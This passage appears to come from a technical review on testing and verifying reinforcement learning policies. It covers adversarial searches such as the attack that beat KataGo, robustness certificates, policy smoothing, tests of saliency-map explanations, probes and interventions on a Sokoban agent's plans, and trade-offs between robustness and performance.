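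In one demonstration, Gross and colleagues varied only the initial push on a simulated spacecraft landing on the Moon. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer each found tight clusters of failures. Random tests instead showed that the policy was least safe when the push was downwards and to the right. The clusters partly reflect where each search concentrated, so an evaluator who wants to map the failures also needs random tests.

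### Adversarial observations

A search can also attack what the policy perceives. The fast gradient sign method changes every reading by a small amount ε, in whichever direction most weakens the policy's preference for the action it would otherwise take:

ŝ = s + ε × sign(∇L)

L measures how far the policy's output has moved from its original choice, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the readings. Computing this gradient requires access to the network's parameters.

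Gross and colleagues applied this attack to a policy that must rock a car out of a valley. The attack changed the policy's action mostly at the start and while the car was building up speed. But a changed action is not necessarily a failure, because the car may still reach the top. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) also use attacks that target the return itself. One of them searches for the false reading that would make the policy choose the action with the lowest predicted return.

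### Trained opponents and the Go program KataGo

In a game, the main disturbance is the other player, so an evaluator can search for failures by training an opponent. The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and others (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo's network and trained a second program only to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

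The adversary won without playing Go well, and amateurs could beat an early version of it. Its main strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The strategy also works against other strong Go programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

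Years of games against strong players had not exposed this weakness, because strong players don't normally play that way. The result refutes the claim that KataGo can beat any opponent, but not the claim that it beats strong players who play normally.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and others (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own by training new attackers against each:

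| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, so a test with the old attacker would have suggested that the problem was solved. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to stop particular examples without learning to recognise the danger in general.

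The attackers could play as many training games as they needed against a frozen program and use its network to predict its replies, which gave them a large advantage over an ordinary opponent. Such a test may exaggerate the practical risk for a policy that nobody outside the laboratory can query freely. But Pelrine's wins show that once someone has found a weakness, others can exploit it without that access.

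### What an unsuccessful search is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence for the claim only if it was a severe test, meaning that it would probably have found a violation had there been one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison of search methods on requirements that each system can violate, although their systems are engineering models, not reinforcement learning policies. For four requirements, the table shows the number of successful searches out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful ones. FReaK, the strongest competing tool on all four, learns a simplified model of the system and searches that model.

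| Requirement on | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| A car's gear changes | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| A neural-network controller | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |
| A steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

Random search found no violation of the speed requirement in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. Keeping the throttle fully open violates the requirement. The language model, GPT-5 mini, tried this first every time because the inputs were named "throttle" and "brake". In a separate experiment, a smaller model given only numbered inputs needed 25.2 simulations on average and found no violation in one of ten attempts.

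On the neural-network controller, the language model did much worse than random search. It was limited to 100 simulations, while the other methods were allowed 1,500. This explains part of the difference, but random search needed only 38.6 simulations on average. A developer who relied on either method alone would have wrongly cleared at least one of these systems.

A report of an unsuccessful search should state what the search was allowed to vary, which method it used, how many runs it made, and whether the same search finds failures in policies known to have them. Uesato and colleagues tried a simple search that reran each policy from every starting position where it had failed during training. This search often found a failure far sooner than random testing did, but it found none for one of the five humanoid policies. That policy had learned to handle all those positions but still fell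 when started from others.

A search proves that a policy has no failures only if it covers every case. Connect Four has only seven opening moves, and Gross and colleagues tested a trained second player against all of them. It won after four and lost after three. A robot has infinitely many starting positions, so ruling out failures requires reasoning about whole sets of positions at once.

### Certificates from smoothness

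A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a policy's behaviour under stated assumptions. One kind relies on smoothness. If a small change in the observation can change the policy's output only slightly, an attacker restricted to such changes can do only limited damage.

For every layer of a network, a program can compute a number that limits how much the layer magnifies a change in its input. Multiplying these numbers together gives L, a limit for the whole network. The certificate that Pedley and colleagues use states that an attacker who changes each observation by at most ε can lower the expected return by at most

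2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × R_max × c × L × ε

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and c depends on how the policy chooses actions. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, c is 1/4.

This guarantee is often too loose to be useful. At γ = 0.99, the part before c is 19,802 × R_max. The discounted returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 × R_max, so the certificate is informative only if c × L × ε is below about 0.01. If the network has three layers that can each magnify a change five times, L is 125 and the certificate is informative only for changes smaller than about 0.0003. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and derive a sharper one that depends on the states the policy visits.

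They also prove that pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, can never make this guarantee worse, because it can never increase L. But the policy itself may become more sensitive. For example, if two paths in a network carry the same signal with opposite signs, they cancel, and the output doesn't depend on the input. Pruning one path lowers L but makes the output respond to the input.

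### Reachability and model checking

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states and calculates every state the policy could take the robot to from them. If none of these reachable states is in the forbidden region, the policy is safe from every starting state. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so the analysis uses simpler shapes that are certain to contain it.

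Suppose a robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a person and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. At every step its policy moves it closer by 20% of the remaining distance. A simple analysis tracks the range of distances and the range of movements separately:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range (m) | 1.00–1.20 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Calculated range (m) | 1.00–1.20 | 0.76–1.00 | 0.56–0.85 | 0.39–0.74 |

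The robot obeys the rule for all three steps, but the analysis can't prove it because its range extends down to 0.39 metres. The analysis allows for a robot that starts close and moves as far as one that started further away, which never happens under this policy. Better methods track how position and movement depend on each other, but they need more computation. The rule may still hold when a proof fails in this way, because a failed proof is not a counterexample.

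Model checking divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and examines every route between them. It can handle complicated temporal rules and produces a counterexample when a rule fails in the model. The obstacle is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten cells per variable, a robot described by two variables needs 100 cells. The simulated humanoid has 21 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed, so it has 42 variables and would need 10⁴² cells.

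*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) ranks verification methods by the size of system they can handle, with certificate functions first, reachability analysis in the middle and model checking last. A certificate function assigns a number to every state. A barrier function, for example, is positive only in safe states, and the proof shows that the policy can never take it from positive to negative. Researchers can train a neural network as the barrier function, but training checks this condition only at sample states, so a separate program has to verify it everywhere.

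Network size also limits verification. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools accept only simple feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth. Today's most capable robot policies often use transformers or diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun. For now, their safety depends largely on counterexample search and on monitors that stop the robot when something seems to be going wrong.

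All these proofs also assume a model of the environment. If the real floor is more slippery than any floor the model allows, a collision can still happen even though the proof is correct.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced policy smoothing in 2021. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation before each action. The noise makes a true observation hard to distinguish from one that an attacker has changed slightly, which guarantees that a small attack cannot change the outcome very often. This guarantee applies to networks of any size, because the evaluator only has to run the policy.

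Let p be the probability that the policy completes its task with the noise but without an attacker. If the attacker's changes have a total size of at most ε, the probability of success under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the calculation is:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645
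2. ε/σ = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5
3. 1.645 − 0.5 = 1.145
4. Φ(1.145) ≈ 0.87

The policy therefore succeeds in at least 87% of episodes, whatever the attacker does within this limit, even if each change depends on everything that has happened so far. For stronger attacks, the guaranteed success rate falls to 74% at ε = 0.2 and 36% at ε = 0.4.

An evaluator estimates p from a finite number of episodes, so a safe calculation uses the lower confidence limit for p. If the policy succeeded in 950 of 1,000 noisy episodes, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.937, and using it instead of 0.95 reduces the guaranteed success rate from 87% to 85%.

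The limit ε applies to the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every step:

ε = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_T²)

If the changes are spread equally across an episode, a total of 0.1 allows a change of only 0.01 per step over 100 steps and about 0.003 over 1,000. The guarantee therefore gives long episodes very weak protection against an attacker who can interfere at every step. It covers only changes to observations, not a push or a slippery floor, and it applies only to the policy with the noise added, not to the same network without it.

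Attacks and certificates together narrow down the worst-case success rate. Suppose the strongest attack tried within ε = 0.1 lowers the smoothed policy's success rate to 91%, and the certificate guarantees at least 87%. The true worst case then lies between 87% and 91%. For a large policy without a useful certificate, the attack still gives an upper limit, but the lower limit is zero.

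## Testing explanations of why a policy acts as it does

A counterexample shows that a policy breaks a rule, but usually not why. Good behaviour can be just as hard to explain. An agent that rarely touches an enemy in Amidar may be detecting enemies and steering away from them, or it may be following a memorised path, as Littman's tests suggested a DQN agent was doing. The enemies walk the same loops in every game, so both explanations fit all ordinary play, and recording more games will not show which is right.

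An intervention can separate two explanations if they predict different results. Tosch and colleagues tried this in Toybox, their editable versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. By default, the Amidar enemies follow a fixed table of positions. The researchers replaced the table with three other rules, which made the enemies zigzag across the board, turn at random, or chase the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent coped surprisingly well at first because it used its jumps to get past the enemies. With jumping disabled, it died quickly under every rule except the table it had trained on.

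This result supports the memorised-path explanation, but the player may have died quickly partly because the game was harder. Enemies that follow the table return to their usual loops at the next step, wherever the researchers put them, whereas under the other rules they stayed near the player. Having a person or a planning program play from those positions could show whether it is possible to survive without jumping.

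In Space Invaders, the team tested whether an agent takes cover under the three shields. If it does, removing two shields should make it spend more time under the third. The positions it occupied most often did not change. However, random moves score fairly well in this version of the game, so the agent may have had little reason to learn to hide.

### Changing pixels, game state or the network

Evaluators can intervene in three places, and each kind of change tests a different claim:

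| What changes | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | Blur part of the screen | Whether the network's output depends on those pixels |
| Game state | Move an enemy and let the game redraw the screen | Whether behaviour depends on where the enemy is |
| Internal activity | Set some of the network's internal values to zero | Whether the network uses those values |

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) also classifies changes to an image by what else they alter. A "distortion" changes pixels but leaves the game unchanged. A "semantics-preserving" change alters the game but keeps the concept under study. For example, a Breakout wall with a tunnel still has a tunnel when mirrored. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally alters something else that matters. For example, teleporting the player towards one enemy also changes its distance from all the others.

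### Launch angles and unfinished tunnels

Foley and colleagues changed the game state to test three predictions about the two PPO-trained Breakout agents described earlier. They ran 30 trials per condition, each with one life and the equivalent of four minutes' play.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the ball at an unusual angle | The agent returns the ball at any angle | Largely correct, with widely varying scores |
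| Leave one brick on the whole board | The agent hits it quickly wherever it is | Median time from 20 to 400 steps, depending on the brick |
| Leave one brick in one column | The agent quickly finishes the tunnel in any column | Median time from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick |

The fuller version of the launch test that Tosch and colleagues ran in 2019 covers 72 angles, five degrees apart. The agent never scored when the ball started horizontally, but scoring from there is impossible because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls for ever. When the launch was nearly vertical, the agent that had trained for 50 million steps sometimes hit the ball straight up and down with the centre of the paddle and made no progress. It did well at other angles, although training had included only a few launch angles. This is good evidence that it can handle unusual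 openings, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar angles in general, since the ball also changes direction many times during an ordinary game.

The tunnel test had a sharper prediction, that an agent aiming at tunnels should finish one on the left about as quickly as the matching one on the right. In the 2019 test, the agent cleared one central column very quickly. It was slower on the column to the left of that one and on some bricks in the upper left, and its times for everything else were about equal. These times fit the habitual aim described earlier.

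The agents were also slow to hit many of the bricks on the single-brick boards, so this failure may simply mean that they could not aim well enough to finish most tunnels. The tests therefore refute the claim that these agents can aim at a tunnel anywhere on the board, but an unfinished tunnel might still influence their moves. Foley and colleagues suggest that the agents may instead have been slow because they had memorised sequences of moves or had learned only to keep the ball in play.

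### Saliency maps and the claims based on them

Much of the evidence for tunnelling came from saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. One common method blurs a small region of the screen and measures how far the output moves:

saliency of region i = size of [ f(s) − f(s with region i blurred) ]

Here s is the screen and f(s) is the network's output. Other methods use gradients, cover whole objects with the background colour, or read the weights that some networks assign to parts of an image. All of them can show that an area matters to the network, but a person has to work out why.

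Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated a bright area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence, which came from playing more games in one case and from changing the game in the other two. In one of those two, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet, as their explanation predicted.

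Some of the other claims would fail Popper's test because no result could count against them. One paper interpreted a map from the game Seaquest as showing that the agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is hard to say what observation would show that the agent had *not* misunderstood. To avoid such claims, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B

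An explanation of a policy's behaviour can link a set of things on the screen (X), what the network has learned about them (R), and behaviour that an observer can check (B). For Breakout, the explanation might be that the bricks are salient (X), the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel (R), and it moves the paddle to send the ball there (B). An evaluator can then change the bricks and see whether the saliency and behaviour change as predicted.

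The older practice continues despite this advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that studies typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists saliency maps, mostly tested on Atari games, among the main kinds of explanation.

### Three explanations put to the test

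Atrey and colleagues applied the template to agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They changed the game state in Toybox and measured the average saliency in a box around the object in question.

The Breakout study slid the wall of bricks sideways. If the network responds to tunnels wherever they are, the bright area on the saliency map should move with the tunnel and stay about equally bright. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The original brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The network might still recognise tunnels in some places, but the map did not show that it has a general concept of a tunnel.

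The second study concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player. The proposed explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its position on a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of 50 games for each. The agent earned less reward in all four conditions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The table shows how strongly the change in reward was correlated with the change in saliency, using the method that covers whole objects:

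| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Resets to zero every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Takes a random value every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stays fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its results show that all but one are significant. The p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, but successive steps in a game are not independent. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation (0.274²).

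Changing the score did affect how the agent played, as the map had indicated. But the score's brightness on the map did not show how badly each change would harm the agent, or what the network used the score for.

The third study tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. In ordinary play, the blurring method gave correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, four of the five correlations were indistinguishable from zero and the fifth was −0.13. Something else that varies during play, such as the player's location, may have produced the original pattern.

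The paper describes the blurring results as showing no correlation, which fits the intervention much better than ordinary play. The results still support its broader conclusion that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, but that testing those explanations takes an experiment. The third study also measured saliency rather than survival, so evidence about whether an agent avoids enemies has to come from its behaviour, as in the test with new enemy movements.

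Saliency methods are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network in advance. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) offers a system whose workings are fully known. It rebuilds the Atari console in software so that gradient-based explanation methods can run on it, and the rebuilt console matches a reference emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 supported games. A researcher can now use a method to identify which part of the machine controls a pixel, then check the answer. The paper demonstrates this only for the path from joystick to screen. A method that passes could still fail on a trained network, which may be organised quite differently from a machine that people designed.

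### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's plans

A stronger case for an explanation comes from a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a model of how the game works. It plays well and solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving. This might be because it plans ahead, or because it has learned a complicated set of rules of thumb.

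The researchers say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences, and lets the result influence its behavior. They looked for two pieces of information about each square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

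To look for this information, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. For each possible value k, the probe computes a score from these numbers, written g:

score for k = w_k · g

The probe picks the value with the highest score. It has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can compute little itself. As a control, similar probes were trained on the board itself. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better, so the network had already computed much of the information they decoded. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input improved the results only a little, which suggests that the network stores the information square by square.

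*General agents contain world models* (2025) objects that this kind of evidence can leave it unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent, the probe or both. The small probes and the control partly address this objection. But even if the information is in the network, the network may not use it.

Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, on which the agent normally takes the short one. To make the network represent value k at a square, they added the probe's weights to its internal values:

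g′ = g + w_k

The team added "never" to every square on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, the team repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

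| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are averages over five probes. The trained probes did better than the random ones in every comparison, with the smallest advantage for box routes in layer 1. The random results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random changes also diverted the agent quite often. Without the random control, a reader might have attributed all those diversions to the plan.

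The claim that the agent uses this information survived a test that could have refuted it, but other parts of the explanation are less certain. With only two routes available, an agent that avoids the short one has to take the other, even if nobody has given it a new plan. When the researchers left out the "never" part, success fell much more for the agent's own routes than for box routes. They suggest that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

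The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which a decoded plan heads into a dead end and then changes. A more systematic test used levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and three to solve at least half of those with the longest. A search that works back along the corridor would produce this pattern, but so might any computation that passes information gradually from square to square, whether or not it compares alternative plans.

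### A second look at the same kind of network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a separately trained network of the same design, though the two papers share an author. They found the plans without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels" that represent future movements. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right.

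To test this, they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the larger drop might have come from erasing more channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

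Changing the channels directly to make the agent take a different action worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. Using probes worked in 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the experiment did not separate those cases.

An explanation that specifies a mechanism can also predict the effect of changing the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues identified weights that extend a path from one square to the next. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 × 40 level. One level is a small sample, but the prediction was risky, since arbitrary changes to a network's weights rarely improve it.

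### When an intervention misleads

A failed prediction counts against an explanation only if the intervention changed what the evaluator meant to change. Blurring creates screens that the game never produces, and the network's response to them may reveal little about ordinary play. Internal changes have the same problem. When Bush and colleagues added the probe weights too strongly, the agent succeeded less often, probably because the network's activity no longer resembled anything from training. The erasing method of Taufeeque and colleagues reduces this risk by letting the network recompute the missing values. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, applies six interventions of increasing severity to the model's hidden reasoning so that the study's conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

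Interventions are harder to interpret when an agent has memory. If an evaluator moves an enemy in the middle of a game, a recurrent network may still hold information about its old position. The agent's next move then reflects a conflict between its memory and the screen that would never arise in normal play. Atrey and colleagues studied agents without this kind of memory and warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent ones. Making the change before the episode starts avoids the conflict, but the evaluator then can't test how the agent responds to sudden events.

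An explanation may also fit only one trained network. The two Breakout agents preferred different parts of the wall, so an account of one agent's habits would have been wrong about the other. Taufeeque and colleagues mostly analysed one network, but found similar path channels and path-extending weights in four others trained with different seeds. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in networks of other shapes and, in preliminary tests, in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

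The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a claim about part of a network as a statistical claim about an average over a stated population of interventions. On this view, a success rate of 98.8% on hand-made levels with two routes applies only to such levels, and an evaluator would need a new sample to make the same claim about ordinary levels.

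### Tests on newer robot policies

Researchers are now applying these methods to vision-language-action models, which mostly learn from demonstrations. One question is whether such a robot follows its instructions or simply does what the scene suggests. Activation patching can test this in four steps:

1. Run the model with the correct instruction and record its internal values.
2. Run it on the same scene with a wrong instruction.
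3. Repeat the second run, but copy the recorded values for one component into it.
4. Measure how much of the original action returns.

Suppose the arm moves 10 centimetres towards the red cup with the correct instruction, 2 with the wrong one and 8 after patching. Patching the component has restored (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75% of the difference.

Repeating this for every component is slow, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. This estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the internal values. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses real patching to check where the estimate is wrong. It finds that sensitivity to altered instructions differs between models, so a result for one robot policy may not hold for another.

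*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives an example of information that a network holds but does not use properly. Probes recovered the link between words and objects more than 99% of the time, yet the models had trouble acting on it. The paper attributes this to a later part of the network, which produces actions. Someone who relied on the probes alone would have missed the problem and concluded that the models understood their instructions.

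In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal values of four models, then changed those values just enough to bring a probe's reading into a chosen range. With π0.5, this helped the robot respect constraints on its behaviour, in simulation and on a real arm, without losing its ability to do the task. The experiment shows that changing these values can control the robot's movements. To show that the values also explain its ordinary movements, an evaluator would have to remove or replace them during normal operation and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

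## Where robustness, transfer, testability and performance conflict

Improving a policy on one measure can make it worse on another. Sometimes the objectives themselves conflict, so no policy can be best on both measures. In other cases such a policy exists, and a better training method would find it. When two trained policies swap ranks between measures, as CogACT and AVA-VLA do in *LIBERO-MOR*, either explanation is possible, because a third policy might beat both of them on both measures.

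### Why guarding against bad cases can cost return

Suppose a delivery robot can take a paved path worth 10 points or a shortcut across grass. The shortcut is worth 22 points if the ground is firm and 0 if the robot gets stuck, and in the training environment each happens half the time. The shortcut averages 11 points, so with ordinary training the robot would learn to take it.

Robust training also considers environments where the ground is soft more often. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, study one common way of defining these environments, the chi-square uncertainty set. If p(s′) is the normal probability of each next state and q(s′) is the altered one, the set contains every q that satisfies

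Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))² / p(s′) ≤ δ

At δ = 0.04, the probability of soft ground can rise from 50% to 60%. The shortcut is then worth 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 points, so the robust choice is the path, which gives up one point per trip in normal conditions. For small δ, the worst-case value is

mean − √(δ × variance)

which here is 11 − √(0.04 × 121) = 8.8. Robust training of this kind lowers the value of an action according to how much its outcomes vary. It can therefore reject an action with a higher average.

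As long as the robot can't see the ground, the conflict comes from the objectives themselves. If it could check the ground before choosing, it would take the shortcut only when the ground was firm, and would average 16 points in normal conditions and 14.8 in the worst case. That beats both fixed choices on both measures, so some of the performance that seems to be lost to robustness is actually lost to poor information.

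### When a nominally optimal policy is already nearly robust

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit on how much average reward per step a policy can lose by ignoring robustness, over an unlimited run with rewards between 0 and 1. The result uses two quantities, σ and H₀. The first, σ, is the largest share of the probability that the altered environment may shift from some next states to others after any action. The second, H₀, is the difference in total future reward between the best and worst starting states under optimal play, or 1 if that difference is smaller.

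Let ρ* be the best average reward in the normal environment, ρ_σ(π) the worst-case average reward of policy π, and ρ_σ* the best worst-case average that any policy can achieve. Then some nominally optimal policy π satisfies

ρ* − σH₀ ≤ ρ_σ(π) ≤ ρ_σ* ≤ ρ*

This is because, at each step, the altered environment can divert the policy to a worse state with probability at most σ. Each diversion reduces future reward by at most H₀, so the average loss per step is at most σ × H₀.

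Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step and H₀ is 20. If σ is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.02, so some nominally optimal policy still earns at least 0.88 in the worst case. Robust training could improve on that by no more than 0.02. If σ is 0.02, the guarantee falls to 0.5, so a serious conflict is possible but not proven.

The theorem covers at least one policy that is optimal in the normal environment, but if several policies tie, training may find a more fragile one. The theorem also assumes that the system always settles into the same set of recurring states, wherever it starts. This excludes a robot that can walk indefinitely if nothing goes wrong but never recovers from a bad fall.

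Robustness can also cost training data. To get within ε of the best worst-case average, when ε is small compared with σH₀, a learner needs a number of samples roughly proportional to

[ min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ² ] / ε²

where H_σ is the counterpart of H₀ in the robust problem. The ordinary problem needs about H₀/ε². If H₀ and H_σ are both 20 and σ is 0.1, the numerator is 60 for the robust problem and 20 for the ordinary one, so robustness roughly triples the data needed. But Yang and colleagues also show that H_σ can be much smaller than H₀. At H_σ = 5 the numerator is 7.5, and the robust problem needs less data than the ordinary one.

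### Robust training that raised nominal scores

By definition, no policy can outscore the optimal policy in the nominal environment. If robust training raises the nominal score, then ordinary training had not found an optimal policy.

Training an agent to withstand disturbances can also improve its performance without them. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained agents on simulated robot tasks alongside an adversary. In one version, the adversary replaced the agent's action 10% of the time. In the other, every motor command was a mixture of 90% the agent's choice and 10% the adversary's. In most tasks, both versions scored higher than the standard algorithm DDPG, with and without disturbances.

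The adversary seems to have helped partly by making the agent explore. On Hopper, the replacement version beat DDPG even without the random noise that agents normally need to explore. It lost its advantage when the adversary no longer acted while the agent was collecting experience. The mixture version kept most of its gain in that test, so something in its learning rule must also have helped. The gain came from fixing weaknesses in ordinary training, so it might shrink against a better baseline.

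The exception was balancing a pole, where the replacement version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for this task, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task.

Later studies also improved robustness without reducing nominal performance, within limits. For example, the robust Go2 walking controller outscored standard PPO in normal conditions and under all but the largest perturbations. Pedley and colleagues gradually removed network weights during training and measured returns with and without attacks on the observations. On Hopper, returns under attack rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed, after which normal performance began to fall. HalfCheetah policies tolerated the removal of about 70%, while on Walker2d robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

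Their theory explains why a moderate amount of pruning works best. It shows that the shortfall under attack is at most the sum of three terms: the original policy's shortfall without an attack, the damage done by removing weights, and the pruned network's remaining sensitivity to its input. Pruning increases the damage but lowers the upper bound on sensitivity. At the best pruning level for each task, returns under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the unpruned network. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best level using the same results.

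Policies that learn from demonstrations show a similar pattern. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, tested vision-language-action models on 80 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Some scenes were clean, and others had 6 to 15 extra objects in the robot's way. The researchers trained π0.5 on different mixtures of demonstrations and compared the results on 12 tasks:

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean scenes | Success, cluttered scenes |
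|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 clean, 4,000 cluttered | 77.9% | 50.2% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| 8,000 clean, 8,000 cluttered | 78.7% | 51.3% |

Replacing half the clean demonstrations with cluttered ones more than doubled success in clutter without hurting performance in clean scenes. Replacing the other half too lowered success by 11 points in clean scenes and raised it by 5 in clutter. Each figure comes from 240 episodes, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance, but the 11-point loss is less likely to be. With the same amount of data, robustness to clutter conflicted with performance in clean scenes only when the training set contained no clean scenes.

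### One kind of robustness against another

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on image changes that do not target a particular network, such as altered brightness, blur and slight rotation. Agents trained to withstand adversarial changes were less robust to these untargeted changes than agents trained normally.

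Adversarial training for images usually allows only tiny changes to each pixel, such as 1/255 of its range. Rotating the screen by a few degrees can turn a black pixel white, a change 255 times as large. This difference explains why adversarial training might not help with rotation, but not why it would make performance under rotation worse. A network trained to ignore tiny changes may rely more on large, high-contrast shapes, which a rotation or a change in brightness alters.

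Other experiments suggest the opposite, though they used joint readings instead of images and so don't test Korkmaz's result directly. Tessler and colleagues found that agents trained against an adversary also performed better with body masses that were not used in training. A heavier robot responds to commands as if something were pushing against it, so the adversary's interference resembled the effect of added mass. Among the online algorithms that Chen, Hu and colleagues tested on Hopper, the one trained against adversarial observations also performed best when its actions were disturbed.

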